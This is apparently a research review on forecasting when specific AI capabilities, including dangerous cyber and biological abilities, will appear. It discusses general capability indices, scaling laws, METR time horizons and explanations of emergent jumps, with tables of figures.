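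*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a larger and more recent test, reached a similar result with less certainty. It used 96 model configurations (a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort) from the July 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, each with results on the same twelve benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so date could explain none of the factor's dominance or a large part of it.

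Zhu also measured how well one number predicts benchmarks that were not used to compute it, because an index automatically correlates with its own inputs. The targets were four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. Release timing and model size together explained 46% of the variance in these targets, the average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%, and a set of three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average only with linear methods. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted these benchmarks less well, the average predicted better.

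An index that explains 77% of the variance still leaves a typical error of almost half a standard deviation. If the models had a standard deviation of ten ECI points, the error would be nearly five points, or about four months of progress. The error could be larger for an unusual ability. When Zhu predicted one of the professional benchmarks, the eleven predictors included the other three, but the index might include no benchmark similar to a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

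Subtracting the scores predicted by release date does not remove the effect of model size. A developer often releases a large model and a small one in the same month, and the large one is better at almost everything. Differences in size can therefore keep the residuals correlated even if abilities have little else in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this using 19 reasoning tasks and 4,395 open models, which ranged from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted by each model's size.

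Kearns's thesis combines two approaches to get more valid measures of ability from benchmark scores. Psychologists use latent factor models, which treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error specific to the test. Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict scores from model size but don't account for such errors separately. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model keeps the hidden abilities and the errors, and makes each ability depend on the logarithm of the AI model's size. It also uses an S-curve instead of the usual factor model's straight line.

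The usual factor model produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while Kearns's model produced three substantial factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the dominant factor as largely a stand-in for size, but one of the thesis's own comparisons casts doubt on this. A version with the S-curve but without the rule about size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up mainly because the curve changed, rather than because size was removed. A technical choice unrelated to the models can thus affect how general their "general capability" appears.

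Kearns then compared how well the approaches forecast scores. For each task, he estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 tasks, fitted a prediction to the lowest 80% of scores and tested it on the highest 20%. This resembles real forecasting, where the strongest models have yet to be built. A scaling law that used only size had an average squared error of 3.56. Observational scaling laws, a 2024 method that replaces size with principal components, had an error of 1.47. The first component held about 80% of the variance in that method's original data. Kearns's model had an error of 1.16, but its advantage over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant. Results on other tasks therefore predicted the top scores much better than size did, but the best way to summarize those results remained unclear.

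A forecast of onset needs a comparison between leading models of about the same date and size, and none of these studies isolates it. Krakauer comes closest by analysing separate periods with four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months and 64% after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This decline would be a problem for a single index, because it suggests that leading models are becoming more specialised. But the periods contain eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that four are too few to confirm a second factor.

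### Correlations from a handful of models

Correlations from only a few models can be badly wrong. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. One of its measures is specificity, the share of harmless records that the model recognises as harmless. On the first nine models, specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. With twenty models, the correlation was 0.16.

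For a correlation of 0.85 among nine models, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.97, which is wide enough to have given some warning. Even that range assumes the nine are a random sample. Leading models are far from that, since a few companies make most of them and each company reuses its methods from one model to the next.

Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between specificity and refusing harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 on seven models but +0.02 on eighteen. When they repeatedly drew seven models at random from the eighteen, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A laboratory that has run a new test of a dangerous ability on only seven models could easily find a strong link with the general score where none exists, or miss a real one.

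The scoring rule can matter as much as the number of models. For the same answers from the same twenty models, R-Judge's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of harmless records correctly judged safe, had a correlation of 0.16. The headline score gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records, so a model that called every record unsafe would get 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. A forecaster who used the headline score would conclude that the ability to recognise danger rises with general knowledge, even though general knowledge had almost no connection with avoiding false alarms.

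## Tests of predicting a specific ability from a general score

Correlations describe existing models, but a forecaster wants to predict results that nobody has seen yet. Researchers test such predictions by hiding some known results, predicting them from the rest, and measuring the error.

Most of these forecasts take two steps. The first predicts a general measure, such as an aggregate score, from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The second predicts a specific result, such as the share of hacking exercises the model solves, from the general measure. The relation is usually a straight line in the first step and an S-curve in the second, like the one in the ECI formula. Predicting the general measure first helps because a specialised test may have results from only a dozen models, too few to show a clear trend over time.

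Some predictions from a formula are harder than others. The easiest is reproducing the scores used to fit it. Ho and colleagues report that their formula explains an average of 71% of the variance in benchmarks with more than 25 scores (an R² of 0.71), but they had used those scores to fit it. It is harder to predict a new model's result on a test from its measured general score. A developer who can do that knows which dangerous abilities to test for first, but only once the model exists. Predicting the date when some model will reach a given result is the only one of these that gives months of warning, but it is harder still because the forecaster must also estimate the general score of a model that nobody has trained.

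### Predicting strong models from weak ones

To fit a conventional scaling law, a developer trains several models of different sizes by the same method. This is expensive, and families of public models usually come in only three to five sizes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead builds scaling laws from about 100 public models from different developers.

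The main analysis used the results of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages. Principal component analysis condensed each model's eight results into three numbers, its capability vector. The first number is a weighted average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the results. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three numbers account for about 97% of the variance.

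A second formula relates the vector to the task that the researchers want to predict:

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three numbers, and the weights β and the constant α come from fitting the formula to weaker models. Within a model family, S₁ rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). But some families get much more capability than others from the same compute, so compute is a poor guide when the models come from several developers.

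To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. The four tasks were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Earlier researchers had labelled these tasks emergent because small models did little better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. The formula predicted the larger models' results accurately. It often predicted where accuracy would start to rise sharply, using models that were only slightly better than chance. Predictions from training compute had much larger errors. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers made the test harder by cutting the compute limit to a quarter and removing a mathematics benchmark from the capability vector.

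They also predicted how well models would work as agents, which act over many rounds instead of giving a single answer. For each of two benchmarks, they left the top tenth of models out of the fit, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 on the other. The predictions for these models were again accurate, although the models used for the fit scored more than ten points lower. Programming results carried a lot of weight in the predictions for both benchmarks. But a handful of held-out models is too few to establish that agents' abilities are predictable in general.

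The best evidence came from models that didn't exist when Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, so the method couldn't have been tuned to them. By September the team had collected 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the published curves for the emergent tasks still fitted. However, each new model's capability vector came from its own benchmark results, which were available only after its release. The test therefore supports predictions about a model that a developer can already run, but it doesn't show whether the method can predict when a capability will appear.

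Applying the method to a new test of a dangerous ability would require testing only a few models. When Ruan and colleagues refitted their curves for mathematics problems with 12 well-chosen models instead of 47, the predictions were about as good. They could also use weak models to predict the gain that stronger models would get from step-by-step reasoning, a form of elicitation. Their agent benchmarks drew on abilities that ordinary benchmarks measure, and the method depends on this. It might therefore fail for an ability such as troubleshooting in a laboratory, which may draw on other abilities.

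### Forecasting benchmark scores from dates

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting a benchmark score from a date or an amount of computing power. Two methods predict the score directly. The other four first predict a general measure, then use it to predict the score. That measure is either the first principal component of a model's benchmark results or its Elo rating from users' votes on the site Chatbot Arena. The forecasts were of the best score any model had reached at a given time, which is what matters for onset.

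Their backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| General measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
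|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the release date to predict the principal component, and then the principal component to predict the specific ability, cut the error by about a third compared with predicting the ability directly from the date. The gain is fragile, though, because using Elo ratings as the intermediate step made forecasts from computing power much worse. The measured errors are also noisy, since only a few models counted as the best of their time. Some test periods lasted just two months, so the backtest gives little idea of how large the error would be a year ahead.

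Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software. Cybench consists of hacking exercises, and RE-Bench of machine learning research tasks on which a human expert scores 1. They used Elo ratings as the general measure because nearly all the leading models had them. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they ran 17 models with a simple agent that had a command line, Python, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. A second forecast added the best public results, which came from agents tuned to the benchmark. METR supplied RE-Bench scores for eight models.

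| Benchmark | January 2026, simple agent | January 2026, best agents | Date of strong performance | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

Strong performance means 90% with the best agents on the first two benchmarks, and a score of 1 on RE-Bench.

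The choice of agent affects the forecast more than the error in the backtest does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one. Using the simple agent moves the forecast date for a 90% score from March 2026 to January 2028. An error of 9.5 points equals only four or five months of progress near the middle of the simple agent's curve, where scores rise by about two points a month.

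Anthropic reported about 81% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest results before January 2026. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, since most of their data came from models that predate reasoning training. This one may have been too high because their S-curve assumed agents could reach 100%, while faulty tasks can make the highest achievable score lower. The other forecasts are harder to check. The figures of 54% and 55% are for the simple agent with models from January 2026, so results from tuned agents can't test them. The RE-Bench forecast likewise assumes the little-tuned setup behind METR's scores. On Cybench, developers allow different numbers of attempts per exercise, so their results are difficult to compare with the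 forecast of 66%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes people, in most cases by paying skilled people to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, and that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

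A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and a program can check the results. The UK AI Security Institute has a similar measure for cyber attack tasks alone.

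A model's horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January 2026 revision that enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes made the trend steeper, with the horizons of the best models since 2024 doubling every 89 days on the new suite, compared with every 109 days on the old suite.

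### Converting the index into a time horizon

Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, using a random 60% of the models with both numbers, and checked it on the remaining 40%, where the R² was 0.85. Results on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond gave an R² of 0.75.

Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data for a comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but this was based on about ten models, and the other benchmarks that beat the index also had few. SWE-bench Verified tests much the same skill as METR's tasks, yet its R² was negative, which means that guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. A single benchmark can therefore be a poor guide, and using the index avoids having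 to choose one.

An R² of 0.85 still leaves a typical error of 39% of the spread between models, on the logarithmic scale. If that spread were a factor of four, predictions would typically be off by a factor of 1.7. The random split also made the task easier than forecasting, because some of the models used for the fit were newer than the models being predicted.

The fitted relation, with the horizon in minutes and C as the model's score in the units of the paper, is

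horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5 has a C of 2.65, so the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20 and the predicted horizon is exp(5.20), or about 181 minutes. Claude Opus 4 has a C of 2.26, which gives an exponent of 3.76 and a predicted horizon of 43 minutes. The table compares these and other predictions with METR's measurements.

| Model | C | Predicted horizon (minutes) | METR, old tasks | METR, January 2026 |
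|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to horizons from the old tasks. Its prediction for GPT-5 was too high compared with the horizon measured on those tasks and too low compared with the one measured on the new tasks. For Claude Opus 4, the prediction was far too low on both sets and fell below METR's 95% interval on the new tasks, 58 to 170 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better than predicted, which would fit the strength of Anthropic's models at long tasks with tools, but two models are little evidence.

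This kind of error can be expressed as time. A typical model would need a score of about 2.49 for a horizon of 101 minutes, but Claude Opus 4 reached it with a score 0.23 lower. Since the best models gain 0.55 units a year, that gap is about five months of progress, or about four with the old tasks. A developer that relied on the index alone would therefore have expected Claude Opus 4's actual horizon five months later than it arrived. For GPT-5, the corresponding error is about one month.

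ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varying the treatment of the human times, for example by taking account of people who had failed at a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at the growth rate in Ho and colleagues' formula. The pace of progress is therefore better established than the date on which models will manage a task that takes a person a week.

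Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for models, while difficulty rose steadily beyond thirty minutes. Models therefore needed much less improvement to go from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks than from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks. Many of the models behind Ho and colleagues' formula passed through the easier range, so the formula could be too optimistic about long tasks.

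### Adding the date

With the index growing by 0.55 units a year, the formula gives a 7.6-fold increase in the horizon each year, or a doubling about every four months. Applying this rate from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives expected dates for horizons of 6, 12 and 16 hours. METR's later measurements provide a check on these dates, although they use the new tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice the figure for GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

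| Horizon | C needed | Predicted date | Model that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2.84 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2, released December 2025 |
| 12 hours | 3.02 | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, released February 2026 |
| 16 hours | 3.10 | June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 |

The combined forecast was on time for the first model, about two months late for the second and about three months late for the third. That is a good result for a formula fitted before any of these models had a measured horizon. A warning three months late is still useful when the lead is ten months.

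But the measurements are too imprecise to show that the forecast was this accurate. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The forecast puts a five-hour horizon in November 2025 and a 66-hour horizon in February 2027, so depending on the model's true horizon, it could have been anywhere from three months too early to a year too late. For Claude Mythos Preview the interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, so the timing error is similarly uncertain.

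The intervals are so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that none takes more than 30 hours. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

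The index has no such limit, so the formula keeps producing horizons that the tasks behind it could not confirm. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 on the public index corresponds to a horizon of roughly 40 hours. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. An error of one tenth of a unit in the forecast index changes the forecast horizon by 45%.

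The index may also rise at a different pace in future. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes a November 2026 METR report on Anthropic's version of the index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If every developer sped up by that factor, a threshold twelve months away at the earlier pace would be reached in just over six.

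Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their method could detect an acceleration in capabilities early. When growth suddenly doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. Such an alarm is a reason to look more closely, but hardly enough for a developer to reorganise its safety work.

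METR has since added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the new tasks include much longer ones and some without a clear right answer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

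Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart, including ones based on the ECI, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of real research task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. That period is short, and Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. Still, METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work, and that performance drops when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The ECI may therefore predict METR's horizon well and still give the wrong date for the onset of a dangerous ability. The error is likely to be smaller where success is easy to check, as in breaking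 into a server, than where each step depends on judgement.

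## Why one ability can jump while the general score rises steadily

Some abilities have gone from almost absent in one generation of models to strong in the next while the general score rose steadily. Researchers call such a jump emergence when the weaker models' results gave no sign of it. A jump can have four different causes, which give forecasters different amounts of warning. The scoring rule may hide gradual progress, the task may require getting many steps in a row right, the network may learn a skill abruptly during training, or people may change how they train or use the model.

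### Pass-or-fail scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large models had. One was simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as their training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, and then accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model, made the same jump at 68 billion. Extending the line through the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either jump.

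Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the scoring. An arithmetic test typically gives a point only if every digit of the answer is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the answer has L digits, the chance of a point is

accuracy = p^L

The table applies this to answers with five digits.

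| Chance that a digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls at a constant rate from row to row, while the share of fully correct answers stays low and then rises sharply. The formula assumes that errors in different digits are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they aren't, but the formula reproduces the published curves quite well.

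Schaeffer and colleagues used the GPT-3 family to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how ability is measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they added more questions, even the small models did better than chance. A model that gets 30% of digits right will produce a perfect five-digit answer about once in 400 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test. The researchers also looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claims depended on exact match or multiple choice scoring, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

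The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answer while their accuracy was still near chance. But they said this neither explained the jump in accuracy nor let them predict when it would come. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper rules out real emergence. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents both positions.

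Schaeffer and colleagues' practical advice is still sound. A jump in the pass rate is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, and testers who want a warning should give credit for partial progress and use many questions. But Wei and colleagues were right that the pass rate can be hard to predict even when underlying performance improves smoothly. For many kinds of harm, the pass rate is what matters, because an attacker gains little from a program that almost breaks into a server. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps only under a pass-or-fail score. A safety team doesn't need to settle that question, because the danger is the same either way.

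Partial credit is also harder to give for dangerous tasks than for arithmetic. An addition problem has one correct answer, which a program can compare with the model's answer digit by digit. But a model may have dozens of ways to break into a network, so the tester has to decide in advance which intermediate steps count as progress.

### Tasks made of many steps

The formula for digits also works for a task in which an agent must complete a series of steps and one failure ruins the attempt. The table uses 32 steps, the length of a simulated network attack that the next section describes.

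| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

The score on a test of single steps would rise from 90% to 99%, which looks like the last small gain before the test saturates. Over the same period, the full attack would go from rarely succeeding to being likely to succeed.

How fast this happens depends on how the reliability of a step changes with general capability. If it follows the ECI's S-curve with a slope of 0.21, the value for ARC-AGI, going from 90% to 99% takes about 11 ECI points, or ten months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The curve for the full attack is about 1.8 times as steep as the curve for one step. The rise is still gradual, but it will look like a jump in the results if only two or three leading models come out in those ten months.

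The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that failures are independent, but neither is true of real tasks. Suppose half of all target networks are easy and half are hard, and the model completes 99% of the steps on the easy ones and 81% on the hard ones. Its average reliability is still 90%, but it now succeeds in 36% of attacks instead of 3%, nearly all of them on easy networks. A forecaster who puts the average into the formula would expect the first successful attacks much too late.

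Recovery from errors makes an even bigger difference. Let r be the share of its failed steps that a model notices and repairs. Its effective reliability is then

p + (1 − p) × r

A model that gets 90% of steps right at the first attempt and repairs half of its failures has an effective reliability of 95%, so it completes 19% of the attacks. If it repairs nine out of ten failures, its effective reliability is 99% and it completes 72%. Better recovery alone could therefore produce the entire jump in the table, even if first-attempt accuracy stayed at 90%. Agents had a lot of room to improve at recovery in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues noted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents often lost track of their progress on long tasks and that even a pop-up advertisement could derail them.

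Some mistakes are irreversible. An agent that sets off an alarm may lose its access for good, and in such cases the simple formula for independent steps is more accurate. So two attacks with the same number of steps can become feasible at quite different times, depending on how easily an agent can recover from mistakes in each.

### Abrupt learning inside the network

Multiplying probabilities explains how gradual progress on each step can produce a jump in the final result but, as Wei and colleagues pointed out, it doesn't explain why the steps themselves rise above chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some simple skills.

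Baherwani and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on when it predicts the next one. They used Pythia, a family of public models with copies saved at many points in training. The study covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. This probability is a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring can't have caused the jump.

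The timing depended partly on chance. Models of the same size learned the task at different points in training, and some of the small ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded.

At the leap, certain heads stopped spreading their attention evenly and began to focus on particular earlier words. To test whether this change caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the copy just after the leap and imposed them on the copy just before it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain, even with the rest of the older copy untouched. They found the same result on three other tasks, including working out which person in a sentence receives something.

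Researchers checked the cause more directly with an artificial task. Each output depended on three of 16 inputs, and the network had to learn which three. Its errors stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly as it found the inputs for one output after another. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct inputs, the network learned the task almost at once. With 32 inputs and no such help, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 training steps, except on the simplest patterns. The hard part was finding the right inputs, and partial progress in such a search barely reduces a network's errors.

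A model's general score can rise smoothly even if the model learns individual skills suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues think their results support a theory by Michaud and colleagues, in which a model acquires many separate skills, each abruptly, and the total rises smoothly. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills at independent, random moments during training. Halfway through, it will have about 500 of them, give or take 16. A forecaster could predict that total quite accurately, but would have only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the model has one particular skill by then.

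It isn't clear how much of this applies to dangerous abilities. All the Pythia models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. A cyber attack draws on hundreds of skills, so success might rise about as smoothly as the general score. But if a model lacks only one of the skills an attack needs, the ability to carry it out would appear as abruptly as that skill.

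### Changes in training, tools and computing time

A better training method can bring an ability within reach of much weaker models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, performed near chance. Google's PaLM did better than chance on all of them with 62 billion parameters and less computing power. Wei and colleagues suspected that PaLM had a better design and better training data, with more languages and computer code, but testing every difference would have been too expensive. Similarly, one team found that training models to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, and another team soon got it to work with 11 billion.

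How people use a model can matter just as much. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Models improved sharply at this once users told them to work step by step, rather than gradually as they grew. Those models could have done it all along with the right instructions, but their earlier scores didn't show this.

Some of these changes, such as reasoning training, also raise the aggregate score. Others, such as hacking tools that a company builds for its agents, are much narrower and may barely change the ECI.

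Users can also buy more computing time for a model after its release, which has a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can change the effective capabilities of reasoning models without further training. The simplest way to use the extra computing time is to repeat the task. A model that completes a 32-step attack about 3% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 97% chance in 100 attempts, assuming that the attempts are independent and the defender doesn't react to the failed ones. The date of onset therefore depends partly on how much an attacker is willing to spend, even though the model's ECI stays the same.

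### A benchmark that is still close to zero

Forecasting a jump with the ECI formula requires knowing the benchmark's difficulty and slope, but a forecaster can't estimate either from scores close to zero.

ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, which people can do. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, measured a score of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model with an ECI of 155.6. In the formula, that score means that the slope times the distance from the model's ECI to the benchmark's difficulty is 5.29. A gentle slope with a difficulty far above 155.6 fits this result exactly as well as a steep slope with a difficulty closer to it.

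| Assumed slope | Difficulty | Wait until a score of 50%, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08, as for WeirdML | 222 | 4 years 9 months |
| 0.21, as for ARC-AGI | 181 | 1 year 10 months |
| 0.51 | 166 | 9 months |

A forecast that assumed ARC-AGI-3 would behave like the older ARC-AGI would have put a score of 50% near the end of 2027. But GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 167, scored 62.7% in September 2026. ARC Prize ran the test with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, so the score can be compared directly with those of other models. The two results imply a difficulty of about 166 and a slope of about 0.5 per ECI point. With that slope and the recent pace of ECI growth, the best models go from 20% to 80% in less than five months.

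Nobody could have known that slope in the spring, when only the first result existed. Even now it only describes the two results, because two results determine two unknowns exactly whether or not the formula is right. Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games after the benchmark came out. If so, some of the rise came from that training rather than from general capability, and a single slope is the wrong way to describe it.

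Small errors in a near-zero score make the forecast even less reliable. If Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25% instead of 0.50%, the forecast date based on ARC-AGI's slope would have been three months later. A couple of lucky successes could account for that difference in score. A score of zero would put no upper limit on the difficulty.

Flat scores can mislead even experts about whether an ability will appear. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its basic design or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, later passed the test without the design change GPT-3's developers had proposed.

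Dangerous abilities pose the same problem. If every model scores close to zero on a realistic test of a biological or cyber attack, today's models are probably safe in that respect, but the ability could emerge in nine months or in almost five years.

### Attempts to forecast jumps

Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably predict when specific capabilities will appear and disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. They also say it is unclear whether new methods will make emergence easier to forecast. The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues are some evidence that capabilities can be predicted, but they relied on models that already scored a little above chance. Other researchers have looked for earlier signals.

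One candidate for a general score is the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text and falls steadily during training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got nearly the same results on twelve benchmarks, whatever their size, so the loss worked as a kind of general score.

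On eight of the benchmarks, results improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were a broad exam and a set of school mathematics problems in English, and one of each in Chinese. On these, every model scored no better than random guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. For the exams, Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring rule was responsible by measuring the probability that models assigned to the right answer. That probability also stayed flat until the loss reached the same level. This is evidence against the view that all emergence comes from pass-or-fail scoring, and it agrees with the later results from Pythia.

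Once researchers know the critical loss, they can predict when another model trained on the same text will reach it. But Du and colleagues stress that researchers can't find that value from models with a higher loss. The value would probably also differ for another mixture of text or another way of splitting text into words. The method therefore predicts an ability's first appearance, which is the one that matters for a dangerous capability, much less well than later ones.

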